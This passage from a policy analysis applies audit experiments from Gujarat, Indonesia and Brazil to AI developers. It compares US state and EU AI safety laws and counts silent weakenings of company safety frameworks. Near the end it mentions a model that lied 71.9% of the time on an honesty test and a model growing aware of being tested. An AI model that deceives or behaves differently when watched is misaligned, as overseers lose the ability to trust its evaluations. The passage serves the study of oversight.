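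In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one honestly. The same could happen under Hadfield's and Ball's proposals, in which private regulators would compete for AI developers as clients. However, Duflo and colleagues report signs that a reputation for accuracy earned Gujarat auditors higher fees, and they think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliably honest without a regulator's oversight. For AI, the safer approach is to let auditors compete on the quality of their methods but have someone other than the developer assign them.

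### Better reports and cleaner factories

To see whether honest reports changed what factories did, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the usual system. When the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, although they believe those readings were genuine.

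The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth or so of the readings, many of which probably stayed above the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Duflo and colleagues examined what the regulator did when its own inspectors found a violation. Its mildest response was a letter, and its most severe were a warning that it would close the factory and an order to cut off the power. It used these severe measures in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, under 40% when pollution was two to five times the limit, and more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

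An honest report therefore posed little risk to a factory slightly over the limit, but a serious one to a very dirty factory. About one factory in ten had lost its power or water supply at least once in the year before the study. The reform made reports more honest everywhere, but factories responded mainly where a serious penalty was likely. This pattern fits the audit condition, in which the reporting terms multiply the penalty.

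The experiment also showed that factories can avoid required audits, which lowers the audit probability, a. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed no audit report, although the official punishment was closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some had closed, changed products or disputed that the rule covered them. Others risked the punishment. The reform did not clearly change the filing rate, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the usual system, especially dirty factories were avoiding audits.

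An AI developer could do the same by refusing access or arguing that the law does not cover its model. In the running example, an honest audit of a developer that has skipped the work has a 60% chance of leading to a fine of 100, so the developer expects to lose 60 once the audit begins. It would rather refuse the audit if refusing cost less than that. The penalty for obstructing an audit should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the shortfall the audit might reveal, and just as hard to waive.

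Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive because they rely on uncertain estimates of pollution damage and count only part of what factories spent to reduce pollution. They also warn that the effects might weaken over time if the engineers who did the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

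### More inspections, and better-chosen ones

A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the first, increased the number of government inspections at some factories. It is relevant to regulator capacity, which in turn affects *a*. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the extra inspections had only a weak effect, which they attribute largely to poor targeting.

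In its ordinary inspections, the regulator visited half the factories less than once a year, while it might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the factories behave, and then simulated different ways to assign inspections. In these simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

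An extra visit to an average factory was therefore worth much less than one to a factory the regulator already suspected. The penalty record from the auditor experiment suggests that this was because many factories were within the limit or only slightly above it, and visiting one of these would rarely lead to a severe penalty.

The value of good targeting complicates the earlier case for random selection, which makes no use of what the regulator knows. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace inspection agency, also finds a large gain from choosing sites well. It uses machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. In its simulations, the agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost and without weakening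 deterrence elsewhere, a gain worth about $1.2 billion to society.

Both results come from simulations based on past inspections, and an AI regulator will have few of those. With ten developers and one audit each per year, it would take a decade to collect a hundred. The regulator could still target audits using signs it can observe, such as an unusually quick release, sudden departures of safety staff, or a request for a waiver. Even Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. A sensible programme might choose most audits on suspicion and the rest by lottery, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding an audit and the regulator could learn whether its suspicions were right.

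### Certain audits and audits by lottery

Extra audits had a much clearer effect in Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost from the prices and quantities of everything that went into it. Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official accounts and treated the difference as missing money. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that was missing fell by eight percentage points.

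This is the most direct evidence on a, because the experiment changed the audit probability by almost as much as possible. It also avoided the problem in the inspection game, where a regulator loses interest in auditing once everyone complies. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* says that the government announced the higher probability to the villages. The government then audited every project in that group, so the villages were right to believe the announcement. The same version reports that the audits reduced missing money by more than enough to justify their cost.

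However, the experiment raised the probability of an audit by a very large amount. If the effect were proportional to the increase, raising the probability by ten percentage points would have reduced missing spending by less than one point. The effect may not be proportional, so a rise from 4% to 30% might have had much of the full effect or almost none. The experiment therefore gives more support to a law that guarantees an audit of every leading developer than to a modest increase in occasional audits.

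Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Greater participation had little effect on average, and reduced only missing wages. Villagers presumably know whether they were paid, but not how much gravel should be in a road. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know that nobody reran a particular test, but not whether all forty tests were done properly, so reports from insiders can help an auditor but not replace one.

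Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these audits to study how an audit affects officials' later conduct. According to Varella, in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the study covers 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which were audited more than once. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is a share of the corruption that would otherwise have occurred, so it can't be compared directly with Olken's eight points, which are a share of the money.

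If a past audit doesn't change the chance of being selected in the next audit lottery, the actual audit probability cannot explain the result. Officials must have changed their beliefs about how likely an audit was or what it would lead to. This supports the mechanism in Lukyanov's model, in which a completed audit makes an inspector more credible. The evidence is therefore about officials' perceptions of a and F, and the rise in legal action suggests that those perceptions had some basis.

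The published version, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2018), estimates that most of the reduction came from officials expecting worse consequences for corruption other than losing an election. This matters for AI companies because voters cannot remove their executives. Legal penalties and career damage are plausible examples of these consequences, and AI executives can face both. Still, an 8% reduction leaves most of the corruption in place. A government that needs nearly every developer to comply should not expect one audit to have a lasting effect.

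### The missing test of renegotiation

None of these experiments changed the chance that the government would cancel a penalty or relax a standard after finding a violation, so they provide no direct estimate of ρ. The nearest evidence is that the Gujarat regulator often sent letters to factories it could legally have fined or closed.

That habit has two possible explanations. The regulator may have had a settled policy of treating small violations lightly, in which case F was small for most factories. Or it may have intended to punish them and then relented because of lobbying, sympathy or fear of job losses, in which case ρ was high. A factory that expects only a letter has the same weak reason to comply in both cases, but the remedies differ. A legislature could correct a lenient policy with a fixed scale of penalties, but if officials were giving way to pressure, that might only move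 the pressure to the legislature.

A direct test would need cases where some violators received unexpected relief and similar ones did not. Researchers could then check whether compliance fell in either group or among other firms that had watched them. They would also need an independent measure of compliance, such as the Gujarat backchecks, because a government that relaxes a rule will record fewer violations even if nobody changes their behavior.

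### From factories to AI developers

The backchecks in Gujarat worked because pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit. The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could repeat the measurement with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. A second auditor could similarly count Calder's test logs. It is harder to check whether its engineers properly repaired a dangerous ability, since two competent auditors might disagree and the regulator might not know which was right. Paying auditors for accuracy could then backfire, because they would earn more by guessing the second auditor's likely conclusion.

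*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, compliance was expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, government bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

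Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of these arrangements worked, so their comparison shows what governments do, which may not be what they should do. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. They would leave audits of a company's management and security largely to private firms under public supervision. Under this division, checking that Calder ran its forty tests would fall mostly to private firms, and the Gujarat evidence on private auditors is most useful there. Public bodies would take a direct part in judging the repairs. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for its share of the work.

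The small number of AI auditors and developers is another difficulty. The Gujarat experiment had 34 audit firms in its second year, enough for random assignment to prevent a factory from choosing a friendly one. If only three firms can audit an advanced AI model, Calder can build friendly relationships with all three. The regulator would also struggle to tell whether a reform had worked. The Gujarat experiment had pollution readings from hundreds of factories, yet the average reduction was only about twice its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. With ten developers, an equally effective reform could easily go undetected.

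Late audits could also limit the harm in these studies. A factory pollutes every day, so cleaning up after a bad report prevents most of the damage it would have done the next year. Road projects and municipal budgets recur, so officials get repeated chances to learn from an audit. An AI model may do permanent harm before the auditors arrive, so a modest fall in average violations, which was a success in Gujarat, could leave most of the danger in place.

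The audited parties also had little power over the governments that audited them. The Gujarat factories each had less than 100 million rupees (about $2 million) of capital investment, and the Indonesian villages and Brazilian municipalities answered to higher levels of government. Gujarat's industry sued to abolish the audit scheme, arguing in part that the regulator never followed up on the reports, and lost. A leading AI developer has far more money to spend on lobbying and can threaten to take its business abroad, so it probably has a better chance of a waiver than a textile factory in Surat.

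## AI safety obligations on paper and how they have changed

The field experiments did not measure how often governments take back a safety obligation or its penalty. For AI, the nearest evidence is the short history of the rules themselves. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures, and it took effect only in January 2026. So far it is easier to see how governments write and revise these rules than how they enforce them.

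### What the rules require

SB 53 applies most strictly to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

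New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern, though Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both allow only 72 hours to report an incident. The table compares these laws with two California laws about auditors, the European rules for general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Regime | Main requirements | Who checks, and when | Maximum penalty |
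|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and incidents | Attorney General can sue; no regular audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General; no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Independent auditor every year from January 2028; Attorney General enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
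| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state approves expert auditors | State agency, with criteria due by January 2028 | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and stay independent | State agency, from January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; Code signatories keep a safety framework | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
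| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor and the board committee | None |

The state laws let each developer decide most of what its framework contains. If SB 53 applied in Calder's case, the list of forty tests would come from Calder's own framework. Skipping fifteen of them would still be a violation, because the law penalises a company that fails to follow its own framework. But Calder could avoid the violation by shortening the list first. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text therefore seems to let Calder cut the list to twenty-five tests without anyone's permission, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

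The European rules leave developers somewhat less freedom. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. *Silent Revision* reports that signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain how and why each update changed them, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare versions, but the Code doesn't require a developer to list every commitment that changed.

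### Who audits, and who chooses the auditor

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. In the audit condition, this sets the audit probability a at 1 for these developers. The Indonesian road experiment suggests that a guaranteed audit is much more effective than an occasional one.

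The timing of the first audits may limit what they can find. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same date for the start of the duty to publish and implement a framework. An auditor who arrived early in 2028 would therefore have only a few weeks of conduct to examine.

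The developer hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system. Illinois adds some protections that Gujarat lacked. Carahsoft, a technology supplier that summarises the law for its customers, says that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and that a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden. A later investigator could therefore find out what an auditor missed. But none of these protections stops Calder from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

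California's SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The law's final text does not require any developer to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, the court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. Calder would therefore gain less from an audit than under Ball's proposal, which offers audited developers protection from lawsuits.

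SB 813 lets these auditors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a fee for a clean report, but auditors can still hope to be hired again, an incentive that probably did more damage in Gujarat.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before offering the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill was loosened in some ways and tightened in others. An earlier version would have started in 2027. It barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars job negotiations only during the audit, so an auditor could finish Calder's audit on Friday and start discussing a job there on Monday. However, it also prohibits any relationship that would reasonably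 be expected to impair independence, and lets the agency investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register. This broad standard can cover more cases than a 12-month ban, but it is harder to apply and easier to relax.

A federal scheme could replace parts of these laws. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license the organisations that audit large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate any federal rules, including those on audits, that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and that developers can then satisfy the state law by complying with those rules. This avoids duplicate audits, but a generous reading of "equivalent" could weaken the Illinois audit without a vote to amend the law.

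The White House Accord is not legally binding. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It asks each company for internal controls on matters such as cybersecurity and biological threats, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies need not publish the audit results. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but for now the penalty for not complying, F, is zero, apart from any damage to a company's reputation.

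### Whether the fines are large enough

The audit condition gives a rough idea of how large a fine Calder would have to face. Suppose that skipping the safety work saves Calder $10 million, and that an auditor examines it every year, so a = 1. Keep the earlier values of q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, and assume that auditors suppress a fifth of adverse findings and the government cancels a fifth of penalties, so κ = ρ = 0.2. All these values are assumptions. They imply that auditors report 48% of real shortfalls, which is between the 35% and 86% in Gujarat's usual and reformed systems. The condition becomes

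1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × F ≥ $10 million

so F must be at least $31.25 million. The table compares this with several possible fines, assuming that courts always impose the maximum. Calder complies only if the expected extra penalty is at least $10 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected extra penalty, audit every year | Expected extra penalty, 10% chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at $1 million | $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.03 million |
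| Fifteen violations at $1 million each | $15 million | $4.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Fifteen violations, one at $1 million and the rest at $3 million | $43 million | $13.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 3% of an assumed turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | $9.6 million | $1.0 million |
| 3% of an assumed turnover of $5 billion | $150 million | $48 million | $4.8 million |
| 3% of an assumed turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $192 million | $19.2 million |

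A single fine of $1 million cannot deter Calder. Even if the audit were perfect and the government never gave way, the fine could outweigh a saving of at most $1 million. The deepest kind of audit would also cost more than the fine it might lead to, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

If each missing test counts as a separate violation, Calder could face up to $43 million in fines for fifteen violations under the Illinois scale, enough to make it comply. But a court might treat all the missing tests as one failure to follow the framework, or reserve the $3 million rate for a company that breaks the law again after being penalized. A statute that specified how to count violations would remove this uncertainty, and might strengthen the obligation more than a modest increase in the maximum fine would.

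A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but so does the value of an early release. With the assumed audit values, a fine of 3% of turnover can outweigh a saving of up to 0.96% of turnover, or about three and a half days' sales. Calder's shortcut brought its release forward by more than two months. Its older models would have kept selling during a delay, so the saving is much less than two months' sales, but it could still exceed three and a half days' worth.

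Publication may make up for a low fine in Illinois. Suppose Calder loses business when a finding is published, and no official can cancel this loss, so ρ does not apply to it. A loss of about $24 million, combined with a fine of $1 million, would be enough to make Calder comply. That loss is less than 0.5% of sales for a company with sales of $5 billion. The calculation assumes that customers read the summary and care about it, and that the redactions don't hide the finding. The state should therefore insist that the public summary list the required tests the developer skipped.

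### How governments changed the laws

Legislators reduced the maximum fine in both California and New York. In California, amendments to SB 53 cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Other amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made summaries of internal risk assessments confidential. Legislators made these changes before SB 53 passed, so no developer had relied on the stricter version.

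New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Her stated reason for requiring changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026.

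According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, a tenth of the original $10 million, and the maximum for later violations to $3 million, down from $30 million. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027 and limited the strictest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The amendments also required the plans to cover more kinds of risk and created an office to monitor AI development. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can also make rules.

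Hochul's objection may explain the clearer definitions, but it doesn't explain the 90% cut in fines, because a smaller fine doesn't make a vague duty more specific. The wish to match California's law better explains the cut. New York also faced federal pressure. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that Hochul signed soon after President Trump issued an executive order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws he considered harmful to innovation. The original fine of $30 million for later violations would nearly have reached the $31.25 million in Calder's example.

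These amendments came before the RAISE Act took effect, so they reduced developers' duties rather than excusing a breach. They are still evidence about ρ, because a developer that has seen two states cut their fines by 90% may expect the next government to relent too.

Postponements more closely resemble the problem of Calder's waiver. The European Union's Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. These duties are separate from the ones on general-purpose models. Colorado passed its own law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and later replaced it. Companies that had prepared for the original date had already spent money that others saved by waiting, so both groups have a reason to wait the next time a government sets a deadline.

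An audit does not deter companies from delaying in these cases, because a company that misses the original deadline has broken no rule if that deadline was postponed. An early survey of companies' preparations could still help legislators decide whether to postpone. If most companies were ready, the case for giving the others more time would be weaker. If careful companies had tried to comply but failed for lack of technical standards, a postponement would be reasonable.

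A federal law could cancel the state obligations altogether, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. California regulators cannot reduce this part of ρ, because Congress decides whether to override state law.

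### How companies changed their frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, quotes two explanations from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

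Karnofsky cites competition, but he also argues that if admitting a model is dangerous leads to a costly pause, the people who test it have a reason to find it safe. Large fines create the same problem, because they raise the price an auditor can demand for silence. A milder consequence might produce more honest tests. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Another remedy would be to keep the pause and have someone outside the company judge the test results.

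Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher argues that this framework, which the law makes enforceable, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because it is easy to follow. If she is right, the weakness is in the rule rather than the audit. She reads the framework as a critic, since her organisation campaigns for stricter rules.

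A company can also weaken a rule by interpreting it. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework prohibited the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having high cybersecurity capability, but argued that its framework was ambiguous about whether this required certain safeguards. No independent body existed to settle either question before release. An auditor appointed in advance could do so, and would make it harder for a company to claim an exception when a rule becomes inconvenient.

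### Counting announced and unannounced changes

*Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu, examines such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared each version with the next, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one.

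Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the developer or what happened afterwards. He asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. He called the change partially announced if the account named only the general kind of commitment, and silent if it did not mention even that.

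| Material changes in the eight revisions with an account | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions in the sample and gave no account of them. Across all twelve revisions, the developers weakened, removed or moved 230 existing commitments, strengthened 76 and added 173 new ones. Commitments that were weakened, removed or moved make up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, but 48% if the additions are counted too. The overall direction is less clear than the 75% suggests, because some additions may be substantial safeguards and others trivial.

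Developers were less open about the changes that loosened their commitments. They left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 made 86 material changes, of which it fully announced 28. It explained at length why it was loosening commitments that bound it alone, but did not mention, for example, that it had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that has published marked-up texts showing every edit, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

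Some revisions made the commitments harder to audit. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, giving twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The new version compares progress only with "historical rates", although DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number to test against, an auditor would have to argue about whether a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion.

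The legal duty to justify changes had no visible effect, though eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. The share of changes that developers did not fully announce was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. An auditor should use the version of the framework that applied when the developer did its work, and the list would help an auditor who might otherwise use the latest version and overlook a commitment that was in force at the time.

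The main weakness of the study is its coding. A language model made the first classifications, and Zhu reviewed many of them. Language models also did the later checks, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or partially announced. They agreed with him much more on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment, so the evidence on the direction of changes is stronger than the exact figures on how openly they were announced.

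### An earlier set of promises to the White House

The predecessor to the Accord of 2026 was a set of eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company scored a point for each question on which its own public documents showed it had done what it promised.

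The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and they had good reasons to keep security details secret. Some also built few models of their own, so the commitment on weights hardly suited them. A high score does not prove that the promises changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work anyway. The results are also almost two years old, and they are most useful as a warning about how commitments are designed. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor these commitments, so even careful researchers could not tell a broken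 promise from one that a company had kept but not documented.

The Accord improves on this by asking for an outside auditor. But the companies don't have to publish the auditor's findings, so a future study might face the same difficulty.

### Learning or pressure

Defenders of these revisions argue that developers and governments are learning. The first frameworks covered dangers that nobody had measured, and some of their promises were probably mistakes. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing technical standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define them. The 173 additions and the parts of the RAISE amendments that required more detail also fit the idea that companies are learning.

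The opposing view is that the rules weaken because they have become expensive. Kaplan's explanation directly supports this, since he cited competitors, not new evidence about safety. The cuts in fines and the tendency to announce weakenings less often also support it. However, *Silent Revision* suggests an innocent explanation for the last pattern: the people who write the announcements may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

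Learning and pressure can both contribute to the same revision. In his account of version 3.0, Karnofsky describes both commercial pressure and a discovery about how a strict rule affects the people who apply it. An auditor would need to determine which changes would have happened without the pressure.

The order of events inside the company would be the best evidence of why Calder dropped the tests. If its engineers found in March that fifteen tests gave meaningless results, and Calder dropped those tests in June before trying them on its new model, it probably learned something. If the new model failed the tests in May and the engineers began to doubt them only in June, Calder more likely acted under pressure. Outsiders cannot see these dates, but an auditor with access to test logs and internal messages could. Auditing how a developer changed its rules may therefore be as valuable as auditing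 whether it followed them.

Comparing developers would also help. A test that is useless for Calder should also be useless for a rival with no release planned, and the rival should be willing to say so. It would be suspicious if each company dropped only the tests that its own next model was likely to fail.

If Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors had made no such promise, it should be willing to restore the promise under a law that binds them all. If it opposed such a law, or supported one only if it didn't require a pause, that would suggest that competition was not the whole reason. A government can be tested in the same way, by whether it restores the original fines once it has written the more specific duties it wanted.

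### What the Accord's audits could change

Even if every company kept its promises under the Accord, overall risk could fall less than expected. Gan models three AI companies racing through a period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. Each company divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The first to finish has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

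Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough to justify the lost time. When the three companies race, that reduction has to be 33 times as large as when they set their pace together. Most of the difference comes from the race for the prize, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

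In the main scenario, the three companies put 50% of their computing power into capability and 5% into safety. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited capability research to the level best for the companies together, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations rather than estimates.

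In the model, audits are a way to increase safety effort. If they made every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the companies would also raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from customers. Once safety research has removed some of the danger, a further month of delay reduces the risk by less, so a company in a race has less reason to wait.

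Gan measures this effect by making safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the companies kept their original pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

These results assume that the audits succeed. The model imposes the higher level of safety effort, and Gan does not ask whether auditors would detect a shortfall or whether a company would be penalized for one. The size of the effect also depends on the assumed danger and the value of the prize. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible for any obligation that covers safety work but not speed. If the same proportion applied to Calder's safety work in the earlier example, the expected harm it prevents would fall from 30 to between 20 and 22, which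 is still more than the work's cost of 10.

Turning the Accord into law would attach a penalty to its audits, but it would not slow the race, because each company could still choose its own pace. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone would achieve only 27% of the reduction in risk that would come from a rule holding all three companies to that same pace. None of the regimes in the table includes such a rule, though an auditor could check compliance from records of how a company used its computers, which may be easier than judging whether engineers repaired a fault.

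## What audits of AI developers have shown so far

An auditor could learn what a developer did from several kinds of evidence, including records of computer use. The developer controls nearly all of this evidence, so the auditor needs to know what each kind can prove and how the developer could stage or withhold it.

### What an auditor could examine

Suppose an auditor checks, three months after the release, whether Calder ran all forty tests, repaired the faults and reran the tests its model had failed. The table lists what the auditor might ask to see.

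| Evidence | What it could establish | How Calder could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Which tests ran, when, on which version of the model and with what result | Write logs for tests that never ran, or leave out runs with bad results |
| Computing records | Whether Calder's machines did enough work for forty tests | Label other work as testing, or omit some machines |
| Staffing records | How many people worked on repairs, and for how long | Assign people to safety work on paper only |
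| Internal messages and decision records | What managers knew before the release and why they went ahead | Hold sensitive discussions by phone |
| Interviews | Habits that nobody wrote down, and doubts about the official account | Choose and coach the people the auditor meets |
| The model and its earlier versions | Whether the auditor gets the same test results as Calder did | Hand over a different version from the one customers use |

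Each piece of evidence is more useful when the auditor can compare it with another. If a log describes a test that needs about 500 hours of computing time, and the computing records for that week show only 20, at least one of the two is wrong. This is why Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect most assessments to combine direct access to a company's systems with documents and interviews.

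Auditors can't make this comparison if the company never kept the records. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. Brundage and colleagues add that fully accounting for computing use is technically difficult, so lighter audits will probably have to rely on what the company reports.

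The released model may also lack evidence that earlier versions contained. Charnock and colleagues explain that worrying behaviour can appear during training and then disappear from view. They cite research finding that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model showed awareness that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20% after further training. An auditor who arrives after release can study such changes only if the developer saved versions of the model during training. A law that relies on later audits should therefore specify what developers must keep and for how long.

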